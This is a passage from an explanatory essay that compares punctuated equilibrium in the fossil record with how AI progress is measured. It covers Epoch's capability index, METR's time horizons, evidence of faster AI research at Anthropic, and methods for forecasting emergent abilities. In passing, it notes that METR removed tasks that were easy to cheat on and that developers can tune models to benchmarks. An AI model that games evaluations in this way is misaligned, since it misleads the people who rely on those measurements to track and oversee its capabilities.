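Stockdale and Benton (2021), in *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs*, estimated κ at about 0.4 for crocodiles and their extinct relatives. A branch ten times as long would then have only 2.5 times the expected variance. This model beat a plain random walk by 22 on a logarithmic scale of evidence. A model that let rates vary freely across the tree beat it by 170. The evidence for uneven rates is therefore much stronger than the evidence that splitting causes them. *Trophic niche shifts and phenotypic trait evolution are largely decoupled* also favours the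 κ model for body size and some other traits in Australasian parrots, but not for their beaks.

Two studies from 2025 give stronger evidence that change is concentrated where lineages split. Peter Wagner and April Wright found that a model in which the amount of change depends on the number of splits fitted a group of early brachiopods, or lamp shells, much better than one in which it depends on elapsed time. Jordan Douglas and colleagues built a model that gives each branch a rate of gradual change and a sudden spike of change at its start, then estimates the two separately. They found spikes in a family of proteins, in the Indo-European languages and in the anatomy of cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses. Cephalopod anatomy seemed to have changed almost entirely in spikes.

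Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They modelled the body sizes of 2,859 mammal species, starting from a random walk along the evolutionary tree. The model could then add a push towards larger or smaller size on any branch, or a change in how widely a group's sizes spread out afterwards. Each addition had to improve the fit enough to justify including it.

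The fitted model included 417 pushes and 119 changes in spread, and the two rarely occurred together. Some pushes were very large. On one branch, the ancestors of a group of baleen whales became almost 100 times heavier within 7.6 million years, and elephant shrews shrank more than 100-fold in 2.25 million.

Pagel and colleagues argue that a biased random walk can explain such shifts without a special mechanism for jumps. If the whales' ancestors had a new generation every ten years, a 100-fold increase in size would require average growth of only 0.0006% per generation. That is good evidence that ordinary evolution could have produced the change, as population geneticists had already argued in 1982. It doesn't show that the change was steady, because a tree gives only the estimated sizes at the two ends of a branch. Most of the growth could have happened in any small part of the 7.6 million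 years.

The results could both be right, though the papers' titles seem to conflict. The mammal tree has roughly 2,860 splits, so at most about 15% of them led directly to a branch with one of the 417 pushes. A small pulse at every split could still be part of the background variation. Douglas and colleagues also studied other groups and other kinds of traits, and they asked how much change comes with splitting, while Pagel's team asked whether large changes require anything beyond small steps with a bias.

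All these methods also depend on which species are in the tree. If an extinct side branch is missing, the split that produced it is missing too, and any change at that split looks like change within a species.

### Separate claims with separate answers

Matthew Pennell, Luke Harmon and Josef Uyeda argued in 2014 that punctuated equilibrium combines four distinct ideas, and that combining them confuses research more than it helps. Evidence for long stability, for example, doesn't support the claim that speciation causes change, but people on both sides had often treated the theory as a single idea.

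Jonathan Rolland and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed avoiding the terms "stasis" and "punctuated equilibrium" where possible. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, reply that most recent challenges to the theory come from changed definitions, not new data. Eldredge and Gould used "stasis" to mean little net change over a species' lifetime. A trait that wanders and ends up close to where it began is in stasis by that definition, but a survey may class it as a random walk. Counting such cases as stasis would raise its share above the surveys' figures by an unknown amount.

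Some results hold however this dispute over words is settled. Stasis is common, and a sustained trend within a species is rare. No single mode of evolution describes all lineages, or even all the traits of one lineage. Phyletic gradualism, as Eldredge and Gould described it, therefore fails as a general account of the fossil record. The claim that most change happens when lineages split remains open, because few studies combine a good fossil sequence with an evolutionary tree, and those that do often have very wide margins of error.

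*Coevolutionary alternation as an ecological cause for stasis* notes that there is also still no consensus on the cause of stasis after 50 years, and proposes that changing relations between predators and prey pull local populations in different directions. Another idea is that selection holds a trait at a fixed optimum while chance pushes it slightly off. If so, traits should fluctuate more in small populations, where chance has more effect. But in the 172 sequences that truly fitted stasis, the size of the fluctuations showed no relation to rough measures of population size.

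The optimum may move. Hunt and colleagues simulated traits that followed a long record of global temperature, and this produced a mixture of stasis, random walks and trends close to the real one. Temperature went up and down, so most of the adaptation cancelled out. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* adds that if the optimum moves too far too quickly, the population dies out before it can follow. The largest shifts would then leave no trace in the fossils, and the survivors would look more stable than their environment. Several of these processes could produce the same sequence, so fitting more curves to single traits is unlikely to distinguish them.

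### What carries over to AI

AI researchers could use the same method. They could fit a line, a smooth S-shaped curve and a sudden step to the same scores and report how well each does after the penalty, instead of judging by eye whether a chart shows a jump. Epoch AI has compared curves in this way for its index of capabilities. Researchers would first need to convert percentages to odds, because a random walk has no ceiling at 100%. A score that goes from 25% to 75% to 96% is then a steady trend, since its odds grow eight- or ninefold at each step.

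The penalty also shows how little some famous charts can prove. The GPT-3 family has only eight models, and with eight data points, a four-parameter model of the curve is penalised about 15 points more than a two-parameter one. It would have to fit dramatically better to justify the extra detail. As with the human skulls, a simple model might score best mainly because there are too few data to support any other.

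A survey also has to include the cases in which nothing happened. Gould and Eldredge asked for this in 1977, but the first large count came three decades later. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they classified every BIG-bench task by eye, including those with smooth curves. A list of striking benchmark results from the past year can't show how common jumps are.

Pennell's objection also applies to "emergence". The word can mean that a score rose steeply, that no one could have predicted the rise, or that something inside the model changed abruptly, and these are separate claims. In the small network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, for example, the sudden improvement did not come from a sudden internal change.

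These numbers don't apply to AI, because evolution and training are different processes. Directional change fit best in 5% of Hunt's sequences, but we can't infer from this how often AI abilities will grow steadily.

AI researchers also have much better access to their subject. Nobody can rerun the history of *Flexicalymene*, but a developer can retrain a small model with 200 random seeds, save as many checkpoints as needed and examine the parameters. AI researchers can therefore test proposed mechanisms by experiment, at least in small models, while palaeontologists have mostly had to leave the question of mechanism open.

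The public record of AI has a bias that the fossil record doesn't, because people decide what goes into it after seeing the results. A developer has little reason to release a model that is no better than the last one, so periods without progress may never appear. Testers drop benchmarks that models have mastered and design new ones that current models fail, so scores on many benchmarks start near zero and stop being recorded soon after they approach 100%. Developers can also train for a benchmark once it becomes well known. Palaeontologists tend to pick interesting lineages too, but a sceptic can go back to the same rocks and measure the dull ones, whereas an outsider can't test a model that a company never released.

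## Whether frontier AI has broken its trend since 2024

Researchers mostly use two measures to judge whether AI progress has sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. To tell whether the models began to improve faster or the tests changed, we need to know how researchers calculate the two numbers.

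### One curve behind both measures

For the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's discrimination, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is the S-shaped logistic curve.

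If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability brings the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. A rise from 88% to 95% therefore reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%.

Epoch can't observe any of these quantities directly, so it looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A new benchmark can therefore change the estimate even for a model that was never tested on it. According to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), the index draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The numbers on the scale are a convention; Epoch originally gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150.

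METR's measure uses the same curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as a way to express AI ability in human terms. For each model, METR fits

chance of success = σ(α × (log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. With base-10 logarithms and an α of 1.4, a model with a horizon of five hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about half an hour.

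The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Long tasks are hard to time this way. In METR's January 2026 suite, contractors had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. Since May, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

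A model with a two-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of completing a two-hour task, but its chance varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Eight curves, four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

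The simplest of the eight curves was a straight line. Another had a single bend, if the data justified one. A third used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and for all other models. The remaining five allowed for smooth acceleration, from a very slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

The researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores, then repeated this, adding one model at a time. They had decided beforehand to look mainly at errors over the following six months. This kind of test doesn't need the palaeontologists' penalty for extra parameters, because a curve fitted to noise tends to predict badly.

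Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best predictor across those three was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for models without written reasoning. The line for reasoning models had a one-off rise and then climbed two to three times as fast as the other.

The slower line does not isolate what written reasoning adds, because within a few months in 2024 developers also used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation to answer each question. One version of Epoch's data also includes only models that had set a record. Once reasoning models held the record, other models could rarely enter that dataset, so the slower line probably describes mostly an earlier period. A better comparison would test the same recent models with and without written reasoning.

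Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The results support a trend break but don't establish whether it was a step or a gradual change of pace. A forecaster also could not have used the best-performing curve in early 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit its second line to.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

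The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use these checks to train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch therefore cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

### How the tasks change the trend

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which changed its estimate of the pace. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, contained scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The table shows how long the horizon takes to double, calculated from three starting dates.

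| Models released from | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models instead of retesting them. Among later models, the new tasks lowered the estimates for the earlier ones and raised those for the recent ones. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions make the trend line steeper, although the models did not change.

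The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old estimate's 95% range of 129 to 211 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Changing the starting date has a larger effect than changing the task suite. On the old tasks alone, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 165 days to 109.

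Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

We should expect this difference. If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. But an error that grew with task length could change the trend. For example, METR might have assigned stronger contractors to harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

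In November 2026 METR revised its test again to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

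These weaknesses show how capable the models were in late 2026, not how fast they were improving. If METR had no earlier results on the same tasks, the models could have been improving on them at any speed.

Data from inside the companies provide some evidence about the rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. This evidence on growth covers only four months, and it compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation rather than with horizons that METR measured.

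### The pace at Anthropic

A separate METR study looked for acceleration at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

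The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so if the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress sped up a second time, after the change Epoch found.

Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean that 1.9 overstates its real progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case 1.9 may be accurate.

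Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single step at Claude Mythos, a new and larger kind of model, with no change of pace before or after it. That reading is hard to maintain because the unreleased models also suggest faster growth. Gaps in the public record resemble missing rock layers, but METR could examine some of the unreleased models that outsiders can't access.

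On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. The chart doesn't name the unreleased models, so dprkay had to guess which of them belonged to the Mythos family. It also has so few points that a one-off jump is hard to distinguish from a faster slope, though the two would lead to very different scores a year later.

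METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current effect, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

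Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra treats progress as the product of training computation and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total rate to double.

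Finding better methods takes both researchers and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of the researchers' work, so improving methods three times as fast would take nine times as much work. Cotra puts the required multiple at roughly four to nine at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten after several months, because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which is similar, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and the calculation depends heavily on how much researchers can achieve without more experiments.

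### One release in months of progress

A model's lead is easier to judge when converted into months of progress at the previous rate. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equal about four months of progress.

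GPT-6 Astra had come out about two months before Fable 5.2. The old trend would have added two or three points in that time, so Fable 5.2 was only two or three points ahead of the trend. Lee's earlier report had put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below the score Epoch gave it in November. Epoch may have added results or tested the model with different settings in between. Fable 5.2's lead over the trend is about as large as this apparent revision to a single score.

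A week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Two models from different companies at the same level are better evidence of fast progress than one. Still, concluding from these scores that the trend had broken again would require several more records above the old line.

Converting a lead in points into months also depends on which trend one uses. The fitted line for Anthropic's own index rises by about 29 points a year. If its points were equivalent to Epoch's, a five-point lead would equal only about two months of progress.

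### Whether a point always means the same thing

All these comparisons assume that a point represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. In an August 2026 post, Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Temperature does have it, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. We can put AI scores in order, but we have no comparable reason to treat equal gaps between them as equal improvements.

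The gaps between ECI scores depend on the use of a logistic curve. Lewis notes that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, reproduces the benchmark scores about equally well. A rise from 50% to 73% is equal to one from 88% to 95% on the logistic curve, but about three times as large on the straight line. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve has only a minor effect on the broad shape of the chart, and considers changes in the benchmarks a bigger problem.

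Time horizons are measured in minutes, but treating equal numbers of minutes as equal progress leads to odd conclusions. On the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. By that measure, the 426-minute increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On METR's suite, solving another 6% of the tasks roughly doubles the horizon. A steady rise in the share of tasks solved therefore appears as exponential growth in minutes.

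Lewis offers an explanation from research on human test-takers, in which the time people need tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the exponential curve may reflect how people slow down on hard tasks, while the models' ability rises in something closer to a straight line. Plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale, as Epoch did, removes this effect but not the possible change of pace in 2024.

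That change appears in both the ECI and METR's data, but Lewis suggests that both measures might have the same flaw, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Around 2024, testers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. If the ECI doesn't fully correct for this, the same improvement in capability could produce a larger rise in the index.

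METR's suite similarly joins two kinds of task. The easiest quarter consists mostly of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that combine many such actions. If a model must get every action right, small gains on single actions become large gains on the whole task. This is the exact-match effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described, here measured as a time horizon. Progress seems to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the long ones, which they did at about the time of the apparent break.

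An odd feature of METR's results supports this explanation. Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks, but editing the data so that it passes all of them lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits a single curve to short and long tasks. Perfect scores on the short tasks make the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another irregularity by allowing any smooth relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

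The leading models crossed that stretch around the time in question. On METR's revised suite, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. The flat stretch could account for part of the rapid growth between them. Outside that stretch the relation is close to a straight line, so the flat stretch can't explain why horizons kept growing fast after early 2025.

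Release timing also affects the charts. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a far better model and that every other company has given up. A chart that counts new records would show a single step up if Anthropic released the model in one go, but an unprecedented burst if it released 100 small upgrades on the way to the same model. This example concerns rankings and doesn't apply directly to ECI scores. Epoch also still found the acceleration when it filled in daily values between releases, which keeps a period with more releases from counting as faster progress.

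Lewis admits that the argument about the shared flaw is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may have higher discrimination and still measure a real acceleration correctly. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which Lewis's account would explain by its lower discrimination, but the result fits Epoch's account of what developers trained for equally well. Fitting METR's trend to the longer tasks alone and checking whether it still bends in 2024 would help distinguish the two accounts.

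Some claims don't need equal units and so survive the objection:

- The order of two models. If reasoning models outscore other models of the same date, any scale that keeps the order will agree.
- The time between two events. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 about a week after its release, and that week doesn't depend on the size of a point.
- A failed forecast. If someone predicted a score of 160 for a certain date and the best model got 169, the forecast was too low on every such scale.
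- A result on a fixed task. The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range defeated GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, whatever number one assigns to the difference.

The claim that progress became "twice as fast" depends on equal units, because it compares a climb over the lower part of a scale with a climb over the higher part. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic and Epoch's two-to-threefold slope both make this comparison, so they can be right only if the units are roughly equal over the range they cover. The flaw Lewis describes at a join in METR's suite can't explain the second of these accelerations, since models had passed that join well before October 2025. But Anthropic's index has its own weakness there, because the company's models are approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks.

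### Crashing waves and rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) studied sudden progress on ordinary work tasks instead of benchmarks. They described two ways AI might take over work. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, and each improvement in AI moves a narrow band of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success. In a "rising tide", length matters much less, and success improves gradually on short and long tasks at the same time.

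The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. GPT-4 selected tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The final set had 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and five of 41 models answered each example. People with experience of the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also reported how long the task usually takes.

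Overall, 60% of the answers scored at least 7. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length. The same analysis of METR's original data gave a fall of 1.08. The table shows what the two slopes imply for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
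| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

Newer models improved by a similar amount on tasks of all lengths, so the curve relating success to task length rose but kept nearly the same slope (−0.27 for frontier models from 2023 and 2024, and −0.28 for those from 2025). Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Frontier models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

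Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This looks faster than METR's trend mostly because success rates on the MIT curve fall slowly as tasks get longer. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over 15 months increases the log-odds of success by about 0.35 a year. On the MIT curve, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds by only 0.08, which the models gain back in less than three months. With METR's steeper slope, the same rate of improvement would take about 11 months to double the task length. The researchers therefore prefer to report changes in success rates, which avoid this problem.

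We can also use the slopes to estimate how long average success on tasks of a fixed length would take to rise from 10% to 90%. With METR's slope, it would take almost five years at METR's doubling time of 131 days, and a little over three at the faster doubling time of 89 days. At the rate in the MIT data, it would take about 12 years. The change on METR's tasks is closer to a crashing wave, but it would still take years.

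The MIT team tested several explanations for the difference between the slopes. One was that METR's data include tasks that take people only seconds, which nearly all models pass. But removing the shortest tasks changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Another was that combining many models in one analysis could flatten the curve, but the curves for individual models in the MIT data were nearly all just as flat.

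Mistakes in the reported durations are a more serious possibility. If a rater says that a two-hour task takes ten hours, short and long tasks get mixed together and length seems to matter less. The typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 for such mistakes alone to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. Mertens and colleagues call that implausible, although they can't rule out a smaller effect. The same work can take some people much longer than others. Lewis recalls that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks from METR's code.

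Inconsistent ratings could have a similar effect, because random mistakes in a yes-or-no verdict flatten a logistic curve. The MIT researchers thought noise in the ratings was unlikely to bias their results much. If raters made mistakes equally often in both directions, they would have to be wrong 37.5% of the time to reduce METR's slope to the MIT one. No group of answers could then have an acceptance rate above 62.5%, but frontier models reached 70% on tasks of an hour and a half, so balanced mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

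But the two kinds of error could together produce the difference. Raters who were wrong a quarter of the time would halve the slope, and errors in the durations might halve it again. Acceptance rates could still be as high as 75%. People who know the job seem unlikely to rate that poorly, but the study tested its explanations one at a time, so it did not test this combination. Having several people rate the same answers and time the same tasks would show how large the errors are.

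Mertens and colleagues think the type of task may be a more important reason. METR mostly uses software and research problems with a definite solution, where one mistake can make the whole attempt fail, while many O*NET tasks have a range of acceptable answers. The subject alone doesn't explain the difference, because the slope for computing and mathematical occupations in the MIT data was −0.29, barely steeper than the average.

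The format of the tasks may matter more than their subject. Each MIT task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Someone who takes a week to write a report may spend most of it collecting information, talking to colleagues and correcting mistakes. If the prompt already contains the results of that work, the model faces a much shorter task than the person did. METR's tasks keep more of the intermediate steps, because a model has to run programs and respond to the results. This difference would flatten the MIT slope even if all the ratings and durations were accurate.

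Neither slope measures how abruptly a model learns a particular task. A flat line means that a task's length is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. The smooth average could still hide abrupt switches from failure to success on single tasks, as in Michaud's quantization model. GPT-5 partly fits this pattern on METR's tasks, always succeeding at some two-hour tasks and always failing at others. Testing successive models many times on the same O*NET examples would show whether the tide consists of many such switches.

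## Whether a threshold can be forecast before it is crossed

A steep rise in capability that a developer expects is less dangerous than a mild one that surprises it, because a developer that knows its next model will be able to break into company networks can prepare safeguards before the model finishes training.

Smooth progress doesn't guarantee such a warning. Suppose a model handles 96% of refund requests correctly and each new version adds one percentage point. A shop that needs 99% accuracy before it stops checking the answers can stop at the third new version, even though the rate of improvement hasn't changed. A steady improvement can make a model useful to a criminal in the same way.

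Forecasting is much easier once some models have begun to succeed at a task. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but smaller models could already do those tasks to some extent. Snell, Wallace and colleagues studied the harder problem of predicting when models will start to beat chance on a task that all current models fail, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Researchers have tried several ways to find signs of progress that an ordinary test misses.

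### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore let a model keep trying until it had produced one or two correct answers or reached a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated its success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts it needed to get *r* correct answers.

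Like Schaeffer's team, the researchers then assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer follows a scaling law, which gives

success rate = exp(−*c* / *N*ᵃ)

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *a* are constants for the task. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds 0.001% of the time and one with 300 million succeeds 0.1% of the time. A test with 100 questions would probably give both models zero. But the formula predicts a success rate of about 9% at 3 billion parameters and 44% at 30 billion.

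Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question, because questions differ in difficulty. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. The close match was partly luck. With models trained on a different mixture of text, the forecast for the same test was off by about 3%, and a forecast for a task that involves naming films from emoji was off by 19%.

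The method extrapolated only a short distance, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times as much training computation. That model solved only about 6% of the programming problems, so the experiment did not test whether the method can predict mastery.

Hu and colleagues also found that on five of eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples, success grew faster with model size than their formula predicts. They called this "accelerated emergence" and warned that it is hard to predict. The need for several reasoning steps doesn't explain the faster growth. If every step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits success, so success grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

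The researchers favor the explanation that a model has more than one way to solve the task. Suppose one method succeeds 1% of the time in a small model and improves slowly as models grow, while a second starts at 0.001% and improves quickly. In a model ten times larger, each method succeeds about 2.6% of the time. A forecaster who had tracked only the first method would predict 5.5% for a model 100 times the original size, but the second method would reach 32%. The researchers fitted this explanation to the curves afterwards and didn't use it to make a forecast.

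### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a lower level of overall capability than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples lowers this threshold further.

They described each curve with a flat stretch followed by a straight slope:

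score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0)

Here *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and *A* is how fast it rises after that. The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fits a curve for how the threshold moves:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)ᵃ + *C*

Finally, the forecaster sets *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The curve then gives the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

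The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with the 7-billion and 13-billion models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one.

They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict the threshold on the MMLU exams from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass it. The lead was 3.9 times for the GSM8K word problems, 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. With still earlier checkpoints, the forecasts failed, sometimes by a wide margin. If a developer used four times as much computation each year, these leads would equal about six months to a year.

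The method also depends on future models being trained much like present ones. Snell and colleagues used models that differed mainly in size and amount of training data. They correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would pass the MMLU threshold earlier than the first, but they had to fine-tune models from both series to do so. A forecast made before developers adopted large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024 could have been wrong about later models. The researchers add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, and people now use the strongest models as such agents.

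Their most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of hard programming problems that all the LLaMA 2 models failed. They estimated that a model of this kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not test the prediction.

The threshold at which fine-tuned models show an ability can itself matter. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough examples can fine-tune it, so a dangerous ability may be available well before models show it without fine-tuning.

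### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Hu's method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options already succeeds 25% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues investigated another difficulty with these tests in 2024 and found, according to Berti and colleagues, that each step in converting a model's probabilities into an accuracy score weakens the connection with scale.

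The loss on the right answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, which tends to change predictably as models grow. But the model gets credit only if the right answer is more probable than every wrong option, so the score also depends on the wrong options' probabilities. In this invented example, the probability of the right answer doubles on all three questions.

| Question | Right option, small model | Best wrong option, small model | Right option, large model | Best wrong option, large model | Change in result |
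|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 8% | 7% | Wrong to right |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 8% | 10% | Still wrong |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 8% | 9% | Right to wrong |

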